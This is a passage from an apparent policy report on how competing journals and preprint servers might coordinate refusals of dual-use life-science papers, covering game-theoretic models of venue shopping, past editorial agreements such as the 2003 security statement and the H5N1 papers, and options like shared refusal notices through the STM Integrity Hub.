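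| Journal A | Journal B | A's payoff if the cost is 4 | A's payoff if the cost is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Willing to publish | Refuses | 2 | −2 |
| Refuses | Willing to publish | −4 | −8 |
| Willing to publish | Willing to publish | −1 | −5 |

When the cost is 4, the journals face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by trying to publish, whatever B does. If B refuses, A gets 2 by publishing and 0 by refusing. If B is willing to publish, A gets −1 by competing for the paper and −4 by refusing. The same is true for B, so both journals compete for the paper and get −1 each, when they would each have got 0 if both had refused.

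When the cost is 8, A does best by copying B. If B refuses, A gets 0 by refusing and −2 by publishing. If B is willing to publish, A gets −5 by being willing too and −8 by refusing. Each journal would refuse if it were sure the other would too. Sen (1967) called this an assurance problem in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, and game theorists also call it a stag hunt. More generally, if the prize is *g* and the cost is *c*, the journals face a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is between *g*/2 and *g*, and an assurance problem when *c* is above *g*. When *c* is below *g*/2, both journals would rather compete for the paper than see it refused everywhere, so they have no reason to want an agreement, although the public might.

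A believable promise from the rival may be enough to secure cooperation in an assurance problem, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each journal gains by breaking its own promise. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, writes that a utilitarian should want to turn such dilemmas into assurance problems, for example by changing what people gain from following a rule. With a cost of 4, the dilemma would become an assurance problem if criticism took slightly more than 2 points from a journal that published what its rival had refused.

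Even in an assurance problem, refusing takes a good deal of trust. With a cost of 8, A should refuse only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to refuse. If A has no idea what B will do and so treats both choices as equally likely, it should publish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls a game with this property a stag hunt dilemma.

Nobody appears to have measured which game editors face. In the table, refusing is never the better choice when the rival is willing to publish, yet editors have refused papers without any assurance about their rivals, as at least one seems to have done with the horsepox paper. One likely reason, which the table leaves out, is that editors mind causing harm themselves more than they mind another journal causing it. If an editor's aversion to being responsible outweighed the 6 points of prestige, refusing would be the best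 choice whatever the rival did. Such editors do not need an agreement to refuse, but they still cannot stop a less scrupulous venue from publishing.

### The most willing venue

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) applies the weakest-link rule to goods whose total supply equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Keeping a paper unpublished works this way, because 19 strict venues cannot make up for a lenient one. Suppose one of the 20 venues would accept the dangerous paper 90% of the time, and the others 10% as before. The paper then appears 99% of the time. If all 19 stricter venues agree to refuse it, the chance falls only to 90%. If only the lenient venue agrees, the chance is still 86%. An agreement therefore needs both wide membership and the venues that would otherwise accept the paper. Ron Atlas made a similar point about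 countries when 32 editors issued a joint statement on sensitive research, telling reporters, "It can't be done by one country alone" (The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*).

Hirshleifer found that people under-contribute less under a weakest-link rule than when their contributions add up, because a member who holds back cannot rely on the others to cover the gap. This is encouraging for a few similar journals that all want to avoid the harm. Hammond argues that in a large group, one member's choice usually has a negligible effect, so breaking the rule stays attractive unless the payoff jumps when everyone keeps it. The payoff does jump for a dangerous paper, since the last of the 20 venues to join lowers the chance of publication from 10% to zero. But this gives a venue a reason to join only if it cares about the harm and trusts all the others to keep the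 rule.

The more venues there are, the harder it is for an editor to trust that all of them will refuse a paper. To be 60% sure that all 19 other venues will refuse, an editor would have to be about 97% sure of each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an investigation that a single leak would ruin. Everyone gains if nobody leaks, but if each member is as likely to leak as not, only "a very trusting fool" would rely on the rest. In laboratory experiments with the weakest-link game, pairs often coordinate well but larger groups usually fail, although letting players announce their intentions helps.

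### Why the simple model may be too gloomy

As with ordinary rejections, editors' judgements are not independent, and a paper that alarms one editor is likely to alarm another. Suppose half of all dangerous papers are obviously dangerous and each venue accepts 1% of them, while the other half are ambiguous and each venue accepts 19% of them. Each venue still accepts 10% of dangerous papers on average, but with 20 venues the chance that a dangerous paper is published is 58%, rather than the 88% it would be if judgements were independent. If all editors always reached the same verdict, the chance would be 10% however many venues there were.

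That average includes both obviously dangerous papers, which would appear 18% of the time, and ambiguous ones, which would appear 99% of the time. If 18 venues agreed to refuse both kinds, those chances would fall to 2% and 34%. Agreement therefore makes the biggest difference for the papers that experts disagree about, which are also the ones where a refusal is most likely to be wrong.

Few authors would try all 20 venues, and the rejected ecology papers that were eventually published had gone to fewer than three journals on average. If each refusal has a one-in-five chance of making authors give up, the chance that the paper appears falls from 88% to 36%. An agreement among eight of the venues to refuse it then lowers that chance by only about one percentage point if authors know which eight to avoid. If they don't know and try venues in random order, they may give up after trying journals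 that would never have accepted the paper, and the chance falls to about 24%. This benefit disappears if authors who give up on journals post the paper on their own website.

A paper that appears in a minor venue may also do less harm. Suppose the eight members are the leading journals, the authors try them first, and publication anywhere else does half as much harm. If the authors never give up, an agreement among those eight halves the expected harm, although it cuts the chance of publication by less than a fifth. The horsepox case is some evidence that attention matters. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) argues that the published methods led to media coverage that spelled out the implications and so spread the dangerous information efficiently.

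Half is probably too optimistic for skilled readers, who can find the paper wherever it appears. Lewis and colleagues distinguish a few sophisticated adversaries, who may already know the information or could work it out, from a larger number of unsophisticated ones, who might never think of it without publicity. A smaller readership helps mainly against the less skilled. Lewis and colleagues also warn that late attempts at secrecy can draw attention to the information, so a public quarrel over a refusal could undo the benefit.

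### When a veto blocks harmless papers

An agreement that covers every venue creates the opposite risk of blocking harmless papers. Suppose any of 20 members can block a paper for all of them, and each wrongly flags 2% of harmless papers. If these errors are independent, the group would block 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, of harmless papers. The most pessimistic member would decide whether a paper is published, whereas today the most optimistic venue does. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to the veto that each permanent member of the UN Security Council holds.

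Blocking harmless work can also lead to deaths if it delays a vaccine or, as happened with the supposedly new botulinum toxin, keeps other laboratories from finding a mistake. The share of harmless papers blocked rises quickly as members become more cautious. Lentzos wants to require researchers, funders and publishers to prove that work is not dangerous, because the risks are too uncertain to weigh against the benefits. If that standard led each member to flag 5% of harmless papers instead of 2%, a rule letting any one member veto a paper would block 64% of harmless papers.

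Requiring more than one flag greatly reduces these mistakes, but it can let dangerous papers through. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula. If each of *n* members flags a paper independently with probability *f*, the chance that at least *k* of them flag it is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *f* ʲ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. The table applies it to 20 members who each flag 2% of harmless papers. It assumes that the dangerous papers are subtle, so that each member notices the problem only 40% of the time.

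| Flags needed to block a paper | Harmless papers blocked | Subtle dangerous papers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single veto) | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 6% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| 11 (a majority) | Almost none | 13% |

Suppose the group considers 1,000 papers, of which ten are dangerous. Letting any one member veto a paper would block all ten and about 330 harmless ones. A majority rule would block almost no harmless papers but only one or two of the dangerous ones, because most members would miss the problem. Requiring three members to flag a paper would block all or nearly all of the dangerous papers and about seven harmless ones. If the danger were plain enough for each member to spot it 90% of the time, a majority rule would also block nearly every dangerous paper.

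Sah and Stiglitz show that a majority rule is best when members are equally likely to make either kind of mistake and the average project is worth nothing. A group should demand more approvals when its members miss bad projects more often than they reject good ones, and when the average project does more harm than good. The members in the table miss dangerous papers more often than they reject harmless ones. But with only ten dangerous papers in 1,000, the average paper does more harm than good only if a dangerous one does over 99 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. That is plausible for a paper that could help start a pandemic, but not for most papers that make an editor uneasy. The group might therefore reasonably require fewer refusals to block a paper on potential pandemic viruses than to block any other paper.

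These results also depend on members making mistakes independently. If all 20 members wrongly feared the same 2% of harmless papers, every rule would block exactly those papers. A majority of journal editors may also share other biases, such as an interest in publishing striking work. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a vote could include people affected by the decision, or leave out members who would go ahead regardless of the result.

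Finally, 20 evaluations cost more than one and expose a hazardous manuscript to many more people. A panel of five would be cheaper and more discreet. With the same error rates, a panel that needed two flags to block a paper would wrongly block 0.4% of harmless papers but catch only 66% of the subtle dangerous ones. If one flag were enough, the panel would catch 92% of those but wrongly block almost 10% of harmless papers.

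## What have competing journals managed to agree on before?

Competing journals have agreed several times on what authors must do before they can publish, but there is no known case in which they all agreed to refuse a particular paper. The agreements that most changed authors' behaviour required them to release more data, which they could do by uploading a file. The journals' 2003 and 2011 commitments on dangerous research were much looser, and nearly every disputed paper was eventually published.

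### The 2003 statement on publication and security

In late 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Around the same time, journals published papers on a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, a polio virus built from mail-order DNA, and a protein from smallpox virus. Some critics called for a ban on such papers, or at least cuts to their methods sections.

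The American Society for Microbiology, which published 11 journals, pressed the US National Academy of Sciences to help organise a meeting, which took place on 9 January 2003. The next day, a group of editors, scientists and officials met separately to discuss what journals could do. In February, the group published *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003). Fear of the government was part of the motive. Eckard Wimmer, who co-authored the polio paper and signed the statement, said scientists had heard warnings that the government might "put the screws on" (Hagmann, *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*).

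Only half of the 32 signatories were serving journal editors, but these included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). The signatories agreed that some information was too risky to publish, though they could not yet define it. If an editor concluded that a paper's harm outweighed its benefits, the paper should "be modified, or not be published". Editors whose journals had no way of reviewing such papers promised to introduce one and tell their readers.

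None of the signatories promised to tell the other journals when it refused a paper, or to respect another journal's refusal, and nobody had the job of checking what they did. They also acknowledged that scientists spread results through seminars, meetings and websites, which editors could influence only by encouragement.

The statement seems to have led to more review but hardly any refusals. *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the microbiology society's journals quickly set up extra checks by biosecurity experts, according to the 2011 editorial *Dual dual-use research of concern*. In about two months around the time of the statement, *PNAS* flagged 20 submissions and published them all unaltered. *Nature* and its sister journals found a dual-use concern in 28 of the 74,000 biology papers they received between 2004 and 2008, or about one in 2,600. According to the editorial, no journal had yet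 rejected a paper on biosecurity grounds. Harris later described two such rejections, so this was either slightly wrong or soon out of date.

These figures might mean that dangerous papers are very rare, or that editors almost never think the danger outweighs the benefit. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford, thought editors could not make that judgement, since he could not make it himself after 50 years in the field. Donald Kennedy, who had signed the statement as editor of *Science*, set a high bar for refusing papers. After a government advisory board approved a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, he said he would have published it even if the board had objected.

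With so few refusals, there is little evidence on whether authors then submitted to other journals. The statement would not have stopped them, because two journals could both follow it and reach opposite decisions on the same paper. An editor who refused the horsepox paper over biosecurity was following the statement, and so was *PLOS ONE*, which had its own committee weigh the risks and then published it.

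The statement did not lead to a common procedure. Fourteen years later, the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found no mutually agreed approach to publishing such work.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

*Science* and *Nature* came closer to joint action over the bird flu experiments. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted a similar one to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

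In autumn 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the two manuscripts. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. An NIH statement of 20 December 2011, reproduced in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), calls the recommendations non-binding. The government had no authority over either publisher, as the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* points out.

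Both journals nevertheless agreed in principle to redact the papers. Their condition was that the US government develop a way to share the missing details, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that Bruce Alberts, by then the editor of *Science*, asked for a "written, transparent plan" to give the information to responsible scientists who requested it. The journals prepared both full and redacted versions and delayed publication during the discussions.

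This was a voluntary delay, which is easier to agree on than a refusal. The authors had good reason to wait because they could still expect to publish in a leading journal. Fouchier and his colleague Ab Osterhaus did not contest the request to redact, but in *The fight over flu* (Fouchier and Osterhaus, 2012) they objected that researchers everywhere seemed to be following the advice of one country.

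The publicity probably helped too. Each editor could see whether the other had published, and Alberts said the two journals were working closely together, according to AFP's *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy* (2012). That gave each of them some of the assurance that editors normally lack. Either group would also have found it hard to send its paper to a third journal without that journal's editor knowing about the objection.

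### Why nobody could share the missing details

The plan depended on a way to send the full methods only to some scientists, and none existed. In February 2012 the WHO invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read both versions of the papers under tight security. They asked who would decide which laboratories needed the details, by what criteria, and how to send the information securely and keep it confidential.

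Kenneth Berns, a member of the NSABB, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to take on that job. Part of the difficulty was that the case crossed borders. As Berns (2014) explained in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, one laboratory was in the Netherlands, one of the journals was international, and no authority had a recognised right to choose the recipients.

US law also made selective sharing awkward. A 1985 presidential directive leaves the results of basic research open unless the government classifies them. Imperiale and Casadevall, who had both served on the NSABB, wrote in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) that this allowed "nothing in between", except possibly through export controls. They thought classification was impractical because the researchers had done the work in an unclassified setting.

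Research that scientists intend to publish openly is normally exempt from export controls, but the National Academies noted that results can lose this exemption if researchers voluntarily accept limits on communicating them. Sending the missing pages to a laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt, where bird flu was infecting people, might then have required an American export licence.

Under a WHO agreement that took effect in 2011, these countries also share their flu viruses and receive benefits from the research in return. The Congressional Research Service warned that some of them might regard restricted results as a breach of that agreement and become less willing to send samples. Some of the laboratories that most needed the details were in these countries, so a list of approved American and European recipients would have excluded them.

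Finally, many of those in Geneva doubted that the details would stay secret. The methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out much of what was missing. One of the studies had already been described at a conference in September 2011, according to CIDRAP's *Nature calls for publishing full H5N1 studies, pending safety review*. The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers because public health agencies needed the results soon. It thought a sharing system might still be useful in future but would first need international agreement on security, access, governance and liability.

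### The board changes its advice

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's manuscript in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence suggested that knowing about the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and the majority worried that redaction would damage international cooperation.

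The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could help someone cause harm almost immediately, while its benefits for surveillance would take longer. All the members still wanted a secure way to share sensitive information.

Berns gave Holtcamp a blunter explanation, that redaction could not work without a good international way to pass on the details. This fits the board's continued request for such a system. But the members had also seen new data and heard a classified briefing, so some may have decided that the papers were less dangerous than they had thought. The board did not say how much each reason counted.

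*Nature* published its paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* followed in June. Neither group had moved to another journal. *Nature*'s editors said they had made their own decision after commissioning a separate assessment of the risks and benefits.

They also decided that *Nature* would not, as a general policy, redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, its editor, explained the decision to the National Academies in 2016 by raising much the same questions about access and confidentiality as the Geneva group had. He said *Nature* had sought technical assessments of six worrying papers in 2015 and 2016 and had rejected none because of the risk. *Science* later accepted restricted access to data from Microsoft's study of DNA-order screening, so unless *Nature* has changed its policy, the two journals no longer agree on whether restricted access is possible.

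### The 1998 rule on protein coordinates

Journals have done better at making authors share data. A protein's structure is essentially a list of each atom's coordinates. A paper can show pictures of the structure, but other scientists need the coordinates to compare it with other proteins or to design drugs. Since the 1970s, researchers have deposited the coordinates in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

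For years, authors could deposit a structure's coordinates without making them public. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) resolved that authors should deposit their data when they submitted a paper but could withhold the coordinates for a year after publication. The delay let researchers who had spent years on a structure be the first to exploit it. *Nature* adopted the guideline in January 1996 while keeping some editorial discretion, according to the IUCr's *Coordinating Nature* (2019).

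By 1998, solving a structure had become much faster. In *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data* (Bloom, Wlodawer and colleagues, 1998), six scientists proposed ending the hold on coordinates. Floyd Bloom, the editor of *Science*, wrote the introduction. The scientists argued that the hold often lasted longer than it took to solve a structure. They wanted authors to release coordinates no later than publication, and said this would need the cooperation of journals and funders.

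A journal that ended the hold alone might have lost papers from laboratories that wanted the extra year. Bloom wrote that *Science* was holding "cooperative discussions" with *Nature* and other journals, and directed readers to a survey on *Nature*'s website. In July, *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* published editorials on the subject. By January 1999, most relevant journals would accept a paper only after its authors had deposited and released the coordinates, according to a Protein Data Bank newsletter.

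Readers could easily check whether authors had complied. The archive gives each structure a short code, which authors print in the paper and anyone can look up. A reader who wants the coordinates and cannot find them has a good reason to complain to the journal.

Compliance improved quickly. Joel Sussman, one of the six scientists and the head of the archive, reported that authors had asked for a hold on fewer than 22% of the entries submitted through its new software since July, compared with more than 75% of entries a year earlier (Sussman (1998), in *Protein Data Bank Deposits*). The size of the fall is uncertain, because the proposal, which Sussman had also signed, had put the earlier share at nearly half, and the later figure covers only the 813 of 931 new entries that came through the software. Even a fall from nearly half to below 22% within a year would be large.

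Some authors could still have avoided the rule. In January 1999 the crystallographers' union was only considering a shorter hold, so its journals may still have allowed a hold. Sussman did not report where authors who asked for a hold were publishing, and there seems to be no count of papers that moved for this reason. But most authors stopped asking for a hold, which suggests they valued publication in the stricter journals more than a year's head start that was already becoming less useful.

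Funders then made it harder for researchers to avoid the rule by switching journals. NIH (1999) cited the journals' new policies and ended the hold for its grant recipients, wherever they published. The rule also lasted, and most major journals required the release of coordinates by 2020, according to *Impact of the Protein Data Bank Across Scientific Disciplines* (Feng, 2020).

### The evolution journals' data policy

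A group of evolution journals went further and required authors to put all the data supporting a paper's results in a public archive before publication. The editors of several of these journals, including *Evolution*, *The American Naturalist*, *Molecular Ecology* and the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, announced the Joint Data Archiving Policy in 2010 and began to apply it in 2011. Many authors used Dryad, an archive that grew out of the same scientific community.

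The policy let authors keep their data private for up to a year after publication, and an editor could make an exception for sensitive information, such as the location of an endangered species. So the policy did allow for data that might cause harm if made public, although the harm in that example is to rare animals and plants.

Compliance depended heavily on how each journal enforced the rule. In 2013 Tim Vines and colleagues looked for the data behind papers that had all used the same genetic analysis program. If a journal required archiving and made authors state in the paper where the data were, the odds of finding them online were almost 1,000 times those at journals with no policy, enough to turn a 3% chance into about 97%. Weaker policies, including required archiving without such a statement, did only slightly better than no policy. Vines worked for *Molecular Ecology*, one of the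 journals with the policy, but anyone could repeat the search.

An archived data file may still be of little use. In 2015, Dominique Roche and colleagues examined 100 data sets from ecology and evolution journals with strong archiving rules. They judged that 56% were incomplete and that 64% were archived in a way that at least partly prevented reuse. An editor can easily see whether a paper links to its data, but someone has to open the file and understand the study to tell whether the data are complete.

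It is less clear whether authors went elsewhere, because neither team counted those who chose a journal without the policy. The main journals adopted it at about the same time, so an evolutionary biologist who wanted to keep data private would have had fewer familiar journals to choose from, but could still have sent the paper to a general biology journal.

### A shared checklist with a question about dual use

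The most recent agreement involved many of the publishers that an AI-biology group would consider including. At the end of 2017, representatives of *Science*, Springer Nature, Cell Press, PLOS, eLife and Wiley began working with outside specialists on common reporting standards for the life sciences. In 2021 they published the MDAR (materials, design, analysis and reporting) framework, with a checklist for authors.

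Most of the checklist is about whether others could repeat the work. Authors say, for example, where they obtained their cells and how they chose the number of animals. One item covers dual-use research of concern and, like Springer's policy, asks authors to declare any regulatory approval.

Each journal decides whether to use the checklist and how strictly to check the answers. The *Science* journals publish completed checklists with life-science papers, so readers can see what authors declared. Authors have little reason to switch journals to avoid a form that takes perhaps an hour, and probably few have.

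The dual-use item therefore has the same gap as Springer's rule, because researchers on a purely computational project may have nothing to declare. A worried editor could still refuse the paper, but the next journal's checklist would have no question about earlier refusals.

### What the successful agreements had in common

A plausible explanation for these results is that agreements hold best when a few journals dominate a field, authors can comply, and readers can see in the published paper whether they did. The table compares the five cases on these three points and adds a refusal to publish for security reasons.

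| Agreement | Did a few journals dominate? | Could readers see compliance in the paper? | Could authors comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security statement, 2003 | Leading journals signed, but most journals did not | No | Sometimes, by removing details | More review, very few refusals |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Yes, two journals held both papers | Yes, if the papers had appeared with details missing | Yes, but nobody could share the details | Delay of several months, then publication |
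| Protein coordinates, 1998 | Yes, at the top of the field | Yes, through the archive's code | Yes | Far fewer requests for a hold |
| Evolution data, 2011 | Partly | Yes, where journals required a statement | Yes | Much more data online, often incomplete |
| MDAR checklist, 2021 | Large publishers, each with its own practice | Yes, where journals publish it | Yes | Little evidence on the dual-use item |
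| Security refusal | Not if any willing venue will do | No | No, unless the editor offers terms | |

The best evidence is for requiring authors to show in the paper that they followed a rule. Vines and colleagues compared papers that used the same kind of data and found that a rule worked far better with this requirement. Journals that require such a statement may also be stricter in other ways, which may explain part of the difference.

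The cases are weaker evidence on the other two conditions. Authors could comply with all three of the later agreements, so we cannot compare these with an agreement that authors were unable to follow. Researchers could also meet the medical editors' 2005 rule on registering clinical trials, by entering their plans in a public registry. Dominance by a few journals probably helped in 1998 and 2012, but in both cases a government agency also pushed for the same outcome. Some attempts at agreement may have failed early and left no record.

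The table doesn't show whether the service each rule depended on already existed, which may matter just as much. Crystallographers had the Protein Data Bank, and evolutionary biologists had Dryad and several older archives, so editors only had to insist that authors use them. In 2012, two willing journals, two cooperative groups of authors and the US government could not make redaction work, largely because nobody ran an equivalent service for restricted details.

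Researchers also help enforce rules about sharing, because those who want data notice when they are missing. More than 1,000 people protested after *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper. Readers have less reason to object when a journal publishes a paper that another refused as dangerous, because they gain something they can use and few of them know about the refusal. Even sharing rules give way when authors are powerful enough. *Science* made its exception for Celera less than three years after its new rule on protein coordinates.

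A security refusal therefore has few of the advantages that helped the 1998 rule. If the first editor refuses the invented group's paper outright, the group can comply only by giving up on publication, and a second journal can publish the paper without knowing that another has refused it. An offer to publish with the weights under managed access would be closer to the successful rules. The group could accept it and state in the paper where the weights were and who could apply for them. But somebody would have to hold the weights and judge the applications.

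## Which forms of coordination could work?

Publishers can discourage venue shopping by making a refused paper harder to publish elsewhere or by making the first editor's terms easier to accept. A common policy, a review certificate, shared notice of refusals and a joint expert board would mainly do the first. Managed access does the second, because the authors still get their paper published.

The invented group's manuscript is a test case for all five. The first editor offered to publish it if the group put the weights and the antibody results under managed access. The group said no, so the editor refused the paper, and the group now plans to try a rival leading journal. The group has not posted anything online.

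### A common minimum policy

According to WHO, the publishers and editors who met in September 2025 concluded that they needed more uniform ways of assessing dual-use research, more expertise in new fields and better handling of sensitive data and code. The simplest step towards this would be a shared minimum policy. Publishers would agree on a few questions to ask every life-science author, and on which answers require an expert to assess the risk of misuse. The editor could then publish the paper, ask for changes, require managed access or refuse publication.

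Much of the wording already exists. Springer's *Dual Use Research of Concern* covers threats to crops, animals and the environment as well as to people, and it lets the publisher correct, retract or remove a paper after publication. But its declaration, like the one in the MDAR checklist, is mostly about regulatory approval, which the invented group does not need. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested asking what a model can do, such as whether it could increase a pathogen's virulence. A "yes" would trigger a deeper review, while most papers would pass quickly. The form could also include a question about whether another venue had refused the paper or asked for changes because of possible misuse.

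The policy would cover every title the signatories publish, including small journals with no policy of their own. Conferences could add the same questions to their checklists, and Smith and Sandbrink recommend a similar declaration for preprint servers and for sites that host data and code. The policy would not cover publishers that did not sign, personal websites, or companies that never submit papers. It would add little work, since authors would spend a few minutes on the form and editors would need expert advice on only a small minority of papers.

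Authors could lie on the form, but a false statement to an editor is misconduct, unlike a disagreement about risk, and would give the journal grounds for a retraction. The threat of retraction would work only as a deterrent, since retracting a paper does not recall copies of it. Honest authors may be a bigger problem, because a question about earlier refusals could drive some of them to journals that don't ask it. Some machine-learning researchers already avoid conferences that publish rejected submissions.

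A common policy also leaves each editor to judge the paper separately. The rival editor would learn of the first editor's concern but could apply the same policy and reach the opposite conclusion, as editors could under the 2003 statement.

### A review certificate that travels with the paper

Under a certificate scheme, every member journal would rely on one body's judgement of the research. Before starting work, a research group would apply to a recognised reviewing body, perhaps a committee at its university or funder. The reviewers would look at the plans, the training data and the intended release, then issue a numbered certificate setting out what the group could publish openly and what needed restricted access. Each member journal would ask for the number and check with the reviewing body that the certificate covered the manuscript.

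Several proposals come close to this. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that platforms where researchers register their study plans could ask for a hazard assessment, and that journals could later request evidence of it. They also suggest that biosecurity experts review registered reports, a format in which a journal agrees to publish a study based on its plan. Jennifer Gibson of the data archive Dryad told the National Academies workshop that researchers could formally register a risk analysis with a funder, an institution or a preprint server. Being able to list it on their CVs would give them a reason to do it.

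Any journal, conference or preprint server could ask for certificates by adding a box to its submission form. Certificates would have no effect at venues that did not ask for them, and companies and hobbyists would need a reviewing body of their own. Journals would pay little because the reviewing bodies would do the work, but few such bodies exist for purely computational projects. Someone would have to fund new committees and find qualified people to sit on them.

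The main objection is that the group could shop for a lenient reviewing body instead of a lenient journal. One answer is to assign each project to a single body and record every application, including unsuccessful ones. A second body could then reconsider a project only after seeing the first body's file. The reviewers' independence matters too. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that funders and institutional committees may not be objective enough about research they support, and calls for a neutral body, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal.

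Timing is harder to fix because, as Smith and Sandbrink point out, worrying biology research is often exploratory, so researchers cannot fully define their methods and aims in advance. The invented group might have discovered only after training that its model could predict antibody escape. An earlier certificate would not cover that result, and the group might be reluctant to ask for a new one.

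Certificates can help authors. A group whose project had passed could show its certificate to a nervous editor, who would then have less reason to refuse the paper.

### Shared notice of refusals

Preprint servers are the easiest place to start because there are so few of them. Smith and Sandbrink propose that if one server flags a paper as potentially concerning, the others should not post it until it has passed appropriate peer review. They name five major servers: bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv, OSF Preprints and Preprints.org.

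Suppose each of the five servers notices a subtle danger 40% of the time. If the authors try all five, the paper gets posted 99% of the time. If the first server's flag counts at all five, that falls to 60%. For a plainer danger that each server notices 90% of the time, sharing the flag cuts the chance of posting from 41% to 10%. Sharing flags holds up few harmless papers, because only the first server's mistakes affect each one. If each server wrongly flags 2% of harmless papers, 2% are held up, and those authors can still turn to peer review.

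These figures assume that authors choose their first server without regard to its rules. A group that expected a refusal would start with the least strict server, probably arXiv. The proposal also depends on what counts as appropriate peer review. If a journal's reviewers assessed only the science, they could clear the flag without anyone having considered misuse.

There are far too many journals for an informal arrangement of this kind, but they already have some of the technology they would need to coordinate. STM, a trade association for academic publishers, runs the Integrity Hub, which screens manuscripts for signs of fraud. In October 2023 it began a pilot to catch authors who submit the same paper to two journals at once. IEEE, IOP Publishing, Taylor & Francis and Sage were among the first to join (ISSN International Centre, *Research Integrity Tool launched by STM Integrity Hub*).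 In May 2024, *The Research Integrity Hub* (van Rossum, 2024) reported that the tool was checking 20,000 manuscripts a month and that over 1% were duplicates. The Hub as a whole has since grown to 200,000 papers a month and more than 50 publishers (STM, 2026). About 1,000 submissions a month are stopped on suspicion of coming from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

*Duplicate submissions*, Rockefeller University Press's instructions for its staff, explains how a check works. The submission system sends details of each new manuscript to the Hub, which compares them with other manuscripts under consideration. If two match, both publishers get an email showing how similar the abstracts and author lists are. Rockefeller's editors then put the paper on hold while they investigate.

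This would not catch the invented group. Van Rossum explained that the Hub removes a manuscript from the comparison set as soon as a journal accepts or rejects it. That makes sense for ordinary papers, but it means the rival journal's check would find no match.

Publishers could add a signal to the Hub for papers refused because they could be misused. The Hub would keep those records for, say, two years, and a match would prompt the new editor to contact the old one. The message wouldn't have to give the reason for the refusal. Rockefeller's instructions describe a similar precaution. If one publisher marks a duplicate submission as a suspected paper-mill product, the other sees only that the first has confirmed the duplicate.

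The extra running costs would probably be low, although publishers would need legal advice and staff to handle disputes. The notices would reach the Hub's members but would miss machine-learning conferences, preprint servers and independent journals unless they joined. A determined group could also avoid a match by rewriting its title and abstract and changing its list of authors. In 2024 the Hub was planning to compare full texts, which would make a match harder to avoid.

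Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost. *Sharing of Information Among Editors-in-Chief Regarding Possible Misconduct* (Yentis) sets out 2015 guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which allows editors to exchange information only when necessary to deal with suspected misconduct. An editor should normally question the author first, and contact other editors only if the answer is missing or inadequate, or if the problem seems to involve more than one journal. The editor should then tell as few colleagues as possible, stick to the facts and state that the message is not a judgement of wrongdoing.

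Honest researchers who write a dangerous paper have not committed misconduct, so this guidance gives an editor no grounds for warning anyone about them. Publishers would need a new rule and have to tell authors about it before they submit. That would deal with much of the confidentiality problem, but perhaps not with defamation. COPE's discussions with publishers suggested that sharing information could lead to defamation claims even if a journal's website warned authors about it. A notice would be easier to defend if it gave only the journal, the date and the policy under which the editor had refused the paper.

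Authors also need a chance to reply. A reader who commented on van Rossum's article warned that authors could be on an official or unofficial list of offenders without knowing it. For security notices, publishers should show authors the entry, let them attach a response and let them appeal to someone other than the editor who refused the paper. Publishers should delete the entry if the appeal succeeds or if the authors meet the original condition.

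The list could itself lead someone to dangerous work. The Hub could store a scrambled fingerprint of each manuscript instead of its text, but that protects only manuscripts that are still secret. If some had been posted as preprints, a thief with a copy of the list could fingerprint every paper on bioRxiv and see which ones matched. Generating the fingerprints with a secret key kept on a separate system would make this much harder. Recording only refusals over the gravest risks would also help by keeping the list short.

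If editors automatically rejected every listed paper, one editor's mistake would spread to all the member journals, and competition law might be a problem too. A notice that prompts a separate risk review would be better, even though the rival editor could still publish.

### A joint expert board

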